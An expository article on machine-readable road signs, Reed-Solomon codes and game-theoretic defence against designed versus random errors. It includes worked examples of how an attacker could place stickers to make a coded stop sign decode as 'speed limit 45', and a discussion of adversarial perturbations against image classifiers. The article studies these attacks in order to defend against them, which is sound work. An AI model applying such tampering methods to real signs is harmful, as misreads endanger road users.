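# Strategic versus random errors in perception systems: what a game-theoretic model guarantees that error correction does not

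## Background: machine-readable signs, error-correcting codes and games

A machine that reads road signs is what communications engineers call a receiver. The message is the sign's meaning, such as "stop", and the signal is the printed code that carries it. The vehicle's camera records a noisy copy of the signal, because rain, glare, fading or an overhanging branch can alter part of the picture, and the vehicle has to recover the message from that copy. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019) describe sign reading this way in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, with the sign as transmitter and the vehicle as receiver, which lets them use methods that engineers developed for sending data over unreliable lines.

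Errors in the copy can be random or strategic. Random errors have natural causes, such as weather, fading or blur, and do not adapt to the system's design. Strategic errors are designed by an adversary who takes the system's defences into account. The same altered patch of a sign could be either kind of error.

### Smart-code road signs

Driver-assistance systems usually recognise signs from the features that people use, such as shape, colour and lettering. A smart-code sign adds a second pattern meant only for machines. The best-documented version comes from the materials company 3M, where Snyder, Dunn and colleagues described the design in a 2018 white paper, *“Invisible” 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs*. They laminate a bar code onto an ordinary sign, using a film that lets through about 92% of visible light but blocks almost all near-infrared light somewhat above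 900 nanometres. The sign looks normal to a driver, but a camera with a 940-nanometre filter, next to a lamp of the same wavelength, records a grid of dark and light squares.

In May 2017, 3M and the Michigan Department of Transportation announced a four-month test of connected-vehicle technology in a work zone just over three miles long on Interstate 75 (3M, 2017). Snyder and colleagues report that fifteen coded signs stood along the route. Their first system read the codes from about 36 metres in daylight. After they reworked the software and materials, the average rose to 95 metres by day and 86 by night, still short of the 150 metres they consider desirable at highway speed. Batchelor's (2018) conference slides, *3M™ Connected Roads*, instead report twelve signs with invisible codes and a read distance of 150 metres at 60 miles per hour for the Michigan test. Snyder and colleagues' distances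 are more trustworthy because their white paper includes sample sizes and a measure of spread.

Batchelor also reports that Michigan "requested a long-term install", but this does not establish that the installation took place. *Smart signs for driverless cars*, an undated 3M page for Canadian customers, describes the company as "experimenting" with the technology. *Testing of new technology for traffic signs shows great promise*, from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, describes a demonstration of 3M's invisible code in Texas.

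American regulators have meanwhile allowed such codes. The Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) national manual on traffic signs, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), defines "scanning graphics" as graphics designed for scanning by machine. It generally bans them from signs when their purpose is to provide information, but exempts graphics that are meant for driving automation systems and not readily visible to drivers. A separate provision, quoted in a Maryland Department of Transportation (2024) presentation on the manual, requires that codes for driving automation be invisible to the human eye and leave the sign as legible as before. California's manual, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), has the same requirement. The federal revision of March 2026, announced on FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* page, consists of technical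 corrections.

These rules govern how a code must look if a road agency chooses to use one, but they are not evidence that any agency has. It is unclear whether any public road has smart-code signs in regular service in 2026. The firm evidence covers only trials and demonstrations.

### Error-correcting codes

Snyder and colleagues design their smart code so that a vehicle can still read it when something hides part of the sign. They use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair it.

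Such a code uses symbols, each made up of several bits. Designers do best to count errors in symbols because damage to a sign, such as a leaf or a sticker, usually covers several neighbouring bits, and a symbol is wrong if any of its bits is wrong. A codeword is a valid string of symbols, and each codeword stands for one message. Most strings are not codewords. The designer spreads the codewords out among all possible strings so that a slightly damaged codeword is still closer to the original than to any other codeword.

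How well the codewords are spread is what the minimum distance, d, measures. It is the smallest number of symbols in which two codewords differ. The correction radius follows from it:

correction radius = (d − 1)/2, rounded down.

If the number of symbol errors is no larger than this radius, the received string is closer to the true codeword than to any other, so the decoder always recovers the message. Sayin and colleagues write a code as [n, k, d], where n is the number of symbols in a codeword and k is the number in the message before encoding.

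The running example is the Reed-Solomon code [7,3,5] over an alphabet of 8 symbols, one of the codes they test. Each symbol holds three bits, so a codeword of 7 symbols takes 21 bits. A message has 3 symbols, which allows 8³ = 512 different messages and therefore 512 different signs. The minimum distance is 5 and the correction radius is 2.

Reed-Solomon codes, which are also used in QR codes, get their minimum distance from a fact of school algebra. The encoder treats the three message symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most two and evaluates it at seven different points. (The arithmetic is defined so that adding, multiplying or dividing any of the eight symbols gives one of the eight.) The seven values are the codeword. Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree at no more than two points, so two different codewords differ in at least 7 − 2 = 5 places. No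 linear code with the same n and k can do better, because by the Singleton bound d is at most n − k + 1, which here is 7 − 3 + 1 = 5.

Two codewords of this code are 0000000 and 0023113, with the symbols numbered from 0 to 7. They differ in five places, the minimum for any two codewords in this code. Suppose the first means "stop" and the second means "speed limit 45", and the actual sign is a stop sign. The table shows four strings that a vehicle might receive.

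| Received string | Symbols changed | Decoder returns | Mismatch count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0020010 | 2 | 0000000 (stop) | 2 | correct reading |
| 1110000 | 3 | nothing | none | decoding failure |
| 0023100 | 3 | 0023113 (speed limit 45) | 2 | misread |
| 0023113 | 5 | 0023113 (speed limit 45) | 0 | misread |

In the first row, the damage is within the correction radius, so the decoder corrects it. In the second, three symbols have changed, and the received string is more than two symbols away from every codeword. This is a decoding failure, in which the vehicle detects an error but cannot determine what the sign means. In the third row, three symbols have also changed, but they happen to match the corresponding symbols of "speed limit 45". The string is now only two symbols from that codeword, so the decoder wrongly changes it to "speed limit 45". This misread, which Sayin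 and colleagues call a decoding error, is more dangerous than a decoding failure because the decoder delivers a wrong answer in the same form as a right one.

Decoding can fail because most strings lie outside the correction radius of every codeword. There are 8⁷ = 2,097,152 strings of seven symbols. Each codeword has 1,079 strings within its correction radius: the codeword itself, 49 strings that differ from it in one symbol and 1,029 that differ in two. The 512 codewords together account for 552,448 strings, or about 26% of the total, and the decoder rejects the rest.

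The vehicle cannot compute how many symbols have changed, because it has no copy of what the sign originally carried. It can compute only the mismatch count, the number of symbols in which the received string differs from the codeword that the decoder returns. The count is 2 in both the first and third rows of the table, although one reading is right and the other is wrong. In the last row the count is 0, even though the reading is wrong.

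The example code handles random errors well. Sayin and colleagues calculate that when each symbol has a one-in-twenty chance of error, the code yields a wrong sign or no sign about four times in a thousand. 3M's own codes are similarly strong. The version on the Michigan signs has twelve eight-bit symbols, six of them redundant, and corrects up to three symbol errors. Another 3M layout has a long-range part with a correction radius of 2, the same as in the running example.

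### Games

Game theory is the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides. Its basic terms are easiest to introduce with a small example unrelated to signs.

A smuggler can bring goods into a town by truck over a bridge, avoiding $30,000 in duty, or in a smaller load by ferry, avoiding $10,000. An inspector can search one of the two crossings each day. If the inspector picks the crossing the smuggler uses, he seizes the goods, and we assume that neither side gains or loses anything. The inspector and the smuggler are the players. A strategy is a player's plan of action, here a choice of crossing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain equals the other's loss, because the state loses whatever duty the smuggler avoids.

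An inspector who searches the bridge every day loses $10,000 a day, because the smuggler learns to take the ferry. Searching the ferry every day is worse and costs $30,000. The inspector does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of searching the bridge. A smuggler who uses the bridge then costs the state 30,000 × (1 − p) on average, and one who uses the ferry costs it 10,000 × p. Both amounts equal $7,500 at p = 3/4. At any other p, one of the crossings costs the state more than $7,500 on average, and the smuggler will use it. So $7,500 is the value of the game, which is the worst expected loss the defender faces when playing the best available strategy.

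The inspector chooses the odds first. The smuggler may watch both crossings for months, work out the odds precisely and then choose the best response. The inspector's limit of $7,500 still holds, as long as the smuggler does not know which crossing the inspector will be at that day. When one player commits to a strategy first and the other, knowing it, responds as well as possible, the outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

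The limit is an average over many days, so the state can still lose $30,000 on a bad day, but it does not depend on what the smuggler wants. If hiring a boat costs the smuggler $4,000, the game is no longer zero-sum, because a successful ferry trip costs the state $10,000 and earns the smuggler only $6,000. This smuggler is a rational adversary, one who maximises a stated payoff of its own, which need not be the defender's loss. An inspector who knows about the $4,000 can do better by searching the bridge four days in five. The bridge is then worth an average of $6,000 to the smuggler and the ferry only $4,000, so the smuggler takes the bridge and the state's expected loss falls to $6,000. But if the boat is actually free, the smuggler takes the ferry and the expected loss rises to $8,000, above the $7,500 limit that the cautious strategy guarantees.

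A vehicle that watches for tampered signs faces much the same problem as the inspector: it cannot have every sign checked, and the attacker may know how it decides. In the scheme that Sayin and colleagues propose, the defender's strategy is an alert rule, which sets the probability of calling for an inspection at each mismatch count. In the running example, the rule has at most three probabilities, for counts of 0, 1 and 2. Higher probabilities catch more tampering but also produce more false alarms, which are alerts on signs that nobody has tampered with, because mismatches also occur naturally.

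### The claim

In the first version of their paper, from January 2019, Sayin and colleagues claimed that a game-theoretic model can give guarantees beyond those of error correction, because an adversary may design the errors. An error-correcting code guarantees a correct reading as long as no more than a fixed number of symbols change, but an adversary who knows that number can change more.

The authors expect large changes to an infrared code because people cannot see it, and could not easily interpret it if they did, so an attacker has no need to keep the alteration small. Earlier work on fooling sign-recognition systems, with stickers or graffiti for example, mostly concerned alterations small enough that a person would still read the sign correctly. The authors also argue that it is not enough for a defender to predict the attacker's next move and prepare for it, since the attacker can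 allow for the preparation. They point to defences of image classifiers that other researchers had defeated with modest changes to the attack. They therefore choose the alert rule as the leader's strategy in a Stackelberg game, so that it already allows for the best response of an attacker who knows it.

The second version, from June 2019, has a new title, *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, and a different model. It appeared in an IEEE journal in 2020. In the January version, the attacker and the defender had separate cost functions, and the authors proved that the resulting game was equivalent to a zero-sum one. The June version starts with a zero-sum game, in which the attacker tries to maximize the defender's cost, and allows alerts even when the received string matches a codeword exactly. Its abstract cautiously describes the aim as a "certain measure of guarantees against even the worst case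 (intelligent) attackers".

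## Deciding whether errors come from nature or from an adversary

The guarantee that Sayin and colleagues offer is worth the extra effort only when someone might design the errors. If the errors come from nature alone, error probabilities are enough, and a game-theoretic model adds little except work. A road agency therefore has to decide which kind of error it faces before it chooses a method.

### A test for strategic errors

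The test for an adversary is whether the pattern of errors would change if the defence changed. The change should not physically affect how a sign ages. A new film, for example, may fade differently from the old one, which could change the errors even with no adversary. The agency could instead reassign the codewords, so that "stop" is no longer 0000000, or have vehicles call for an inspection at a mismatch count of 1 instead of 2.

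Natural causes of error do not change when the codes change. Fog blurs the new codes as much as the old ones, paint fades at the same rate, and a hedge that covers the lower left corner of a sign still covers it. All of these errors count as random here, even those from the hedge, which are not evenly spread because it hides the same few symbols every day. An estimate that treats the symbols as independent will be wrong about the hedge, but better statistics can correct the estimate.

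Careless graffiti is harder to classify because a person makes it on purpose. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) divides threats into intentional and nonintentional ones, which suits its subject but would misclassify this graffiti as strategic. Somebody who sprays a name across a stop sign without knowing about the infrared code will spray the same name whatever the codewords are, so for the code reader this is random error. The same person may well avoid a sign with a security camera beside it, so graffiti can be random with respect to one defence and strategic with respect to another.

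A sticker designed to cause a misreading fails the test for randomness. The sticker that turns 0000000 into 0023100 works only because the codeword for "speed limit 45" is 0023113, so its maker has to design a new one if the agency reassigns the codewords. If the agency instead inspects more often when the mismatch count is 2, the maker can cover all five symbols in which the two codewords differ and bring the count down to 0.

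An agency can try the test by reassigning the codewords on some of its signs and comparing the errors before and after. A change in the pattern is strong evidence of an adversary, but an unchanged pattern is only weak evidence against one, since an attacker may be slow to notice the new codewords or may not have started yet. A system that is still being designed has no errors to compare, so the agency has to ask who would gain from a misread and could make the sticker.

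Nature and an adversary can also act on the same sign. Suppose a leaf changes the third symbol of the stop sign to a 2, giving 0020000. An attacker who notices the leaf needs to change only two more symbols, instead of three, to reach 0023100. Natural damage thus reduces the protection that the agency may have been counting on against attackers.

The sensible approach is to model natural errors with probabilities estimated from past records, and to let the adversary choose everything a real attacker could choose. That includes the timing, since an attacker can wait for fog.

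Spending on protection can be divided the same way. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) let a defender choose between protection against nature only, against terrorism only and against both. For signs, a coating that slows fading protects only against nature, a tamper-evident mounting protects only against attackers, and extra redundant symbols help against both. Zhuang and Bier add that attackers, unlike weather, can respond to more protection by putting in less effort, because attacks gain them less, or more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success.

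### Why past errors are a poor guide to an adversary

Suppose each symbol has a one-in-twenty chance of error and the seven wrong values are equally likely. Natural errors then turn the stop sign into 0023100 about three times in ten million readings. An engineer working from past records could reasonably ignore an error this rare, but an attacker with the right sticker can produce it at nearly every reading. Only about one in eight of the possible three-symbol changes causes a misread, and the attacker picks one of those.

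A longer record would not help, because how often a pattern occurs naturally has no bearing on how often an attacker will choose it. The attacker may also respond to the defender's own analysis. Brown and Cox (2011) make this argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors, and the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism. The method multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage if it does.

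Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts called most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead trust the experts and try whatever they think is most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then come true.

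Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with 0.6, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each. Under the conventional analysis, the defender expects B and puts all the protection there.

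If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he uses B when it would, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise turns to A. Protecting only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, whereas protecting both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If the attacker can learn little in advance, he chooses B regardless, and the conventional advice is right because protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average and protecting both saves 480,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can discover. Someone who attacks road signs can discover a great deal by trying stickers on a replica until a vehicle misreads it.

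Records of past attacks can point the wrong way even when they are accurate. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two kinds of attack and two kinds of attacker:

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

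B works better than A for both groups, and looks weak in the totals only because the well-trained attackers have mostly used A. A defender who has only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. If the new defences push everyone towards B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which defended the method. Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, and propose estimating probabilities given the present defences, then reassessing them after each new measure. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating probabilities for natural or engineered systems.

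They also argue that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later explained that he had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. His co-authors had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and the State Department had understood much lower odds than Kent's.

In a short reply, *Letter to the Editor* (2011), Ezell and Collins objected, as quoted by Brown and Cox, that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that "simple toy examples" do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

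Brown and Cox are right on the logic, and their examples refute the claim of "no fundamental difference". However, the examples do not show how often the conventional method goes wrong in practice, and Ezell and colleagues' point about clarity still holds. Their remedy, reassessing after every change, is closer to game theory than the dispute suggests, because the leader in a Stackelberg game makes the same reassessment before committing to a defence. Reassessing afterwards leaves the defender exposed in the meantime, and Ezell and colleagues concede that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence.

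### Dividing protection between two sites

Where a defender should spend money depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from an adversary. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the problem of dividing a limited resource between sites for both kinds of risk. The best policy against chance concentrates the resource on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion.

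Suppose an agency has $6,000 to protect signs at two junctions. A misread would cost $100,000 on the main road and $60,000 on the side road, and each $1,000 spent on a junction reduces the damage there by $10,000. One incident will occur. If it is a storm, it hits the main-road sign with probability 0.2 and the side-road sign, which stands under old trees, with probability 0.8.

Spending $1,000 against the storm saves an average of $2,000 on the main road and $8,000 on the side road. The agency should spend its whole budget on the side road, which removes the damage there. The expected loss is then 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000.

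An attacker who saw this arrangement would strike the main road and cause $100,000 in damage. To defend against an attacker, the agency should spend the first $4,000 on the main road, which lowers the possible damage there to $60,000, the same as at the side road. Splitting the other $2,000 equally lowers it to $50,000 at each junction. No other division does better, because moving money from one junction to the other raises the possible damage at the first above $50,000.

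The general formula appears in a later paper by Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*. If site i would suffer damage bᵢ without protection, and each unit of the resource reduces this by aᵢ, then the site should receive

xᵢ = (bᵢ − θ)/aᵢ, or nothing if bᵢ is below θ.

Here θ is the damage that remains at every protected site, and the defender sets it to use up the budget. In the example, θ is $50,000, and the two junctions receive $5,000 and $1,000.

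| Division of the $6,000 (main road / side road) | Expected loss from the storm | Loss to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| $0 / $6,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| $5,000 / $1,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $3,750 / $2,250, in proportion to the damage at stake | $42,500 | $62,500 |

The storm probabilities do not affect the second row, so an agency preparing for an attacker does not have to estimate where he will strike. But it needs to know how much damage each strike would do, and the model assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.

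### The gap in learned classifiers

Vehicles that read ordinary signs rely on learned classifiers, which are programs (usually neural networks) that developers fit to large numbers of labelled images. A classifier has no codewords or correction radius. The nearest equivalent to the radius is how much an image must change before the classifier gives a different answer, and this amount depends heavily on whether the change is random or designed.

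The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier for grey images of 100 × 100 pixels. It has d = 10,000 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "stop" if the total is positive. In this example, every weight is 1 and the total for one image is 20.

An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel by 0.002. Nobody would notice, but over 10,000 pixels this moves the total by 20, to zero, which is the boundary between the two answers. If noise instead brightens or darkens each pixel by an amount s, at random with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out. Their sum is typically about √10,000 × s, or 100 × s, so s has to be about 0.2 before the noise typically moves the total by 20. This is 100 times the attacker's change, a ratio equal to the square root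 of d, the number of pixels.

The same holds when the weights differ. Let w be the list of weights, ‖w‖ its length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and f the total for the image. The shortest change that reaches the boundary points against the weights and has length f/‖w‖. A random change of length t has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along that direction, so it moves the total by about t‖w‖/√d. It therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change, or √d × f/‖w‖, to reach the boundary.

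Noise of that strength changes the answer about one time in six. If the noise may change the answer only one time in a hundred, it has to be about 2.3 times weaker. This lowers the ratio of noise to designed change in the example from 100 to 43, but the ratio still grows with √d.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this relation for linear classifiers and measured it with the stricter standard. They tested a classifier that distinguishes handwritten fours from fives, with the images scaled to length 1. A designed change of 0.08 was enough on average to cause an error, whereas the classifier tolerated random noise of 0.97. The ratio is about 12, close to the simple calculation's prediction of √784 divided by 2.3 for images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

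Neural networks are not linear, so the boundary between two of their answers can curve. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the √d factor still holds, up to constants and with high probability, if the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness at each point on the boundary by the largest ball that fits on either side and touches the boundary there. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Their condition for random noise is that κ times the distance from the image to the boundary is at most 0.2/d, and smaller still for the result to hold with high probability. For the 10,000-pixel image, this condition requires a radius at least 50,000 times that distance.

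The condition is so strict because random noise has to be large to reach the boundary, and over that distance a modest bend could bring the boundary much closer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates it may still show the gap.

Their experiments tested an attacker between random noise and a full attack, who can search for the best change only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. The theory predicts that this attacker needs a change √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. For four networks, with m as small as 1% of d, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the minimum. For pure noise on their largest images the factor is about 400, so a small amount of design in a mostly random disturbance removes most of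 the protection that randomness gives.

Those networks are now a decade old, but newer models still fail when changes are designed to fool them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They attribute this to the variety of images that a network will confidently call, say, a cat. The set of such images has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of real photographs of a single class has roughly 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network would call a cat. They found the same geometry in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

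Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries around 100 test images and found that they lay close to the images in many directions at once. The boundaries curved less within randomly chosen sets of directions than within the directions that favour an attacker, which fits the 2016 account of why noise does so little harm. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it, moved the boundaries further away and flattened them.

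These results show that models are still vulnerable to designed changes, and they make it likely that current models also have a large gap between designed and random changes. They do not establish that the size of the gap still scales with √d. The strongest evidence for that factor is still the proof and measurements from 2016.

### What it costs to treat every fault as an attack

For a sign reader, the first problem with assuming an adversary everywhere would be false alarms. At the one-in-twenty symbol error rate, a vehicle that reads an untouched sign finds a mismatch count of 1 about 26% of the time and a count of 2 about 4% of the time. If every mismatch counted as tampering, a thousand readings of untouched signs would produce about 300 calls for inspection.

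Training a classifier to withstand an adversary lowers its accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes adversarial training as "overly conservative" and proposes that a classifier should withstand most disturbances instead of all of them, which eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. This is reasonable for disturbances caused by weather, but an attacker will look for the ones the classifier cannot withstand.

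The two kinds of robustness therefore need separate tests. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a benchmark for the probability that a classifier stays correct under random disturbances, which they distinguish from whether any disturbance within a given limit can fool it. A developer worried about rain needs to know that probability, but needs the worst-case test if an adversary might add stickers.

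The two junctions show how to weigh the mistakes against each other. Preparing for a storm when an attacker comes costs $100,000 instead of $50,000. Preparing for an attacker when a storm comes costs an average of $50,000 instead of $20,000. If p is the probability that the incident is an attack, the average cost in dollars is 20,000 + 80,000p for the storm plan and 50,000 for the attack plan, whatever p is. These are equal at p = 3/8, so the agency should prepare for the storm if p is lower and for the attacker if it is higher.

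Brown and Cox would object that a defender cannot estimate p. An agency that agrees with them can set a limit on its worst loss and minimize the expected loss from the storm within that limit. If it can bear a loss of $70,000, it should spend $3,000 at each junction. The attacker can then cause no more than $70,000 of damage, and the expected loss from the storm is $38,000.

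## Calculating what the code guarantees and where it stops

The example code protects a vehicle in two ways. Its guarantee for up to two changed symbols depends only on the distances between codewords, so it holds whether the changes come from a wet leaf or a designed sticker. Beyond two, the vehicle is protected only because natural causes rarely change that many symbols, and even more rarely change them into something close to another codeword, whereas an attacker can do both on purpose.

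An agency therefore needs to calculate both a probability for natural errors and the smallest number of symbols an attacker has to change.

### Natural errors

Sayin and colleagues assume that each symbol is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong values are equally likely. The probability of exactly j errors in seven symbols is then

C(7, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ,

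where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j symbols out of seven. In bad conditions, with p = 0.1, this gives 0.4783 for no errors, 0.3720 for one and 0.1240 for two. That leaves 0.0257 for three or more, or about one reading in 39. With p = 0.01, it is about one in 30,000.

Most of these readings are decoding failures, not misreads. We can find the share of misreads by considering the stop sign, 0000000, with exactly three symbols changed. The decoder misreads the result only if another codeword lies within two symbols of it. That codeword differs from 0000000 in at most five places, and the minimum distance is 5, so it differs in exactly five.

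A codeword has five non-zero symbols when its polynomial is zero at exactly two of the seven points. Such a polynomial has the form a(x − r)(x − s), where r and s are the two points and a is any of the seven non-zero symbols. There are 21 pairs of points, which gives 21 × 7 = 147 such codewords.

A misread occurs only when the three errors match three of the five non-zero symbols of one of these codewords. There are 10 ways to choose the three symbols for each codeword, which gives 147 × 10 = 1,470 patterns. No pattern is counted twice, because no string is within two symbols of two codewords. The errors can fall on 35 sets of three symbols, with seven wrong values for each symbol, so there are 35 × 7³ = 12,005 patterns in total. Misreads make up 12.2% of them, and the other 10,535 cause a decoding failure. Because the code is linear (the sum of two codewords is always a codeword), these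 counts are the same for all 512 signs.

The same kind of counting works for larger numbers of errors:

| Symbols changed | Possible patterns | Patterns that cause a misread | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,005 | 1,470 | 12.2% |
| 4 | 84,035 | 20,580 | 24.5% |
| 5 | 352,947 | 99,666 | 28.2% |
| 6 | 823,543 | 210,994 | 25.6% |
| 7 | 823,543 | 218,659 | 26.6% |

Weighting these shares by the probability of each number of errors splits the 0.0257 into a misread probability of 0.0035 and a failure probability of 0.0222. At p = 0.01, a misread happens about four times in a million readings.

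In *The undetected error probability for Reed-Solomon codes*, Cheung and McEliece derived an exact formula for these shares. They found that as the number of errors grows, the share quickly approaches that of a completely random string, which is 26.3% for the example code. McEliece and Swanson's earlier paper, *On the Decoder Error Probability for Reed-Solomon Codes* (1985), gives a simpler upper bound. If a Reed-Solomon code corrects t errors and its length is less than its alphabet size, more than t random errors cause a misread with probability below 1/t!. This bound is as high as 1/2 for the example code, but it shrinks very fast as t grows. The code on the Voyager spacecraft had 255 symbols and corrected 16 errors, and McEliece and Swanson calculated that a random pattern of more than 16 errors would cause a misread less than three times in 10¹⁴.

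Figures like this one can give a false sense of security. Seventeen well-chosen changes, less than 7% of the symbols, would make the Voyager decoder return a wrong codeword. The 12-symbol code on 3M's Michigan signs has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It has a minimum distance of 7 and 256 possible values for each symbol. Only about one in 300,000 random four-symbol patterns would cause a misread, but an attacker needs just one, which changes a third of the symbols. The larger alphabet makes random misreads much rarer without increasing the number of symbols an attacker has to change.

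### Designed errors

An attacker can use any of the 1,470 patterns to cause a misread, but only ten of them, including the change to 0023100, make the stop sign read "speed limit 45". Natural errors also affect a tampered sign, so the attacker may prefer to change more symbols than necessary. With the sticker that produces 0023100, one more error among the five symbols that already match "speed limit 45" usually makes the attack fail. The next table shows how often the vehicle reads "speed limit 45" when the attacker copies three, four or all five of the symbols in which the codewords differ.

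| Symbols the attacker changes | Mismatch count before natural errors | Success at p = 0.01 | Success at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 5 | 0 | over 99.9% | 97% |

Changing five symbols gives the tampered sign the same string as a genuine speed-limit sign, so the vehicle cannot use the code to distinguish them. The five symbols are adjacent in the example, so one sticker can cover them all if the sign prints them in order.

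The agency can make this harder without changing the code by choosing which codeword goes with which sign. Of the 511 codewords other than 0000000, 147 differ from it in five places, another 147 in six and the remaining 217 in all seven. If "speed limit 45" had a codeword from the last group, such as 1111111, an attacker would have to change five symbols of the stop sign instead of three to make it read as "speed limit 45". Three changes would still be enough to reach any of the 147 codewords in the first group, so the agency should give those to signs that would do little harm if read in place of "stop", or leave them unused.

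Leaving codewords unused can also improve the guarantee for every sign. If the agency needs no more than 64 signs, it can limit the code to polynomials of degree at most one. Any two of these agree at no more than one point, so the minimum distance rises to 6. The decoder still corrects two errors, but every misread now takes at least four changes.

### Correcting fewer errors to detect more

Sayin and colleagues also give the standard result that a code with minimum distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors, which is 4 for the example code. But a decoder that corrects two errors cannot also detect every pattern of three or four, because it turns some of them into misreads.

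A designer can choose to correct fewer errors than the code allows. If the decoder corrects t errors, a misread requires the received string to come within t symbols of a wrong codeword, which is at least d symbols from the right one. An attacker therefore has to change at least d − t symbols, or 5 − t in the example. The price is that the vehicle can read fewer untouched signs:

| Errors the decoder corrects | Fewest changes for a misread | Untouched signs not read correctly, p = 0.01 | Untouched signs not read correctly, p = 0.1 |
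|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.003% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0 | 5 | 6.8% | 52% |

A decoder that corrects nothing rejects every sign with at least one error, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8% at the lower error rate and 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% at the higher one. Taking several pictures as the vehicle approaches helps if the errors are different in each. At the higher error rate, the chance of rejecting every picture falls from 52% with one picture to about 4% with five. More pictures do not help when the error comes from a faded patch or a branch that appears in all of them.

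The middle row is a reasonable choice where signs are clean and the agency can tolerate a few unread ones. Whether it helps much against an attacker depends on how hard extra changes are for him. A fourth symbol may matter if he works by hand and fears being seen, but if he prints a sticker at home, changing five symbols is no harder than changing three.

A fixed decoding rule can't guarantee more than this. Even with no correction, five changes are enough to produce a misread that the vehicle accepts without detecting an error. A better code would raise the number of changes needed, but d cannot exceed n, so the correction radius is always less than half the symbols.

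### Random and worst-case channels

Coding theory has studied both kinds of guarantee since the mid-twentieth century. Claude Shannon treated errors as random and asked how much information could get through with a negligible chance of failure. Richard Hamming sought codes that correct every pattern of up to a given number of errors. In *Codes for Adversaries*, Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2024) survey models between these two, and name autonomous vehicles among the applications for which a random model can be inappropriate and a fully worst-case one too pessimistic.

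The comparison is simplest for long binary codes, in which each symbol is one bit. The rate of a code is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent, and the capacity is the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible. If nature flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

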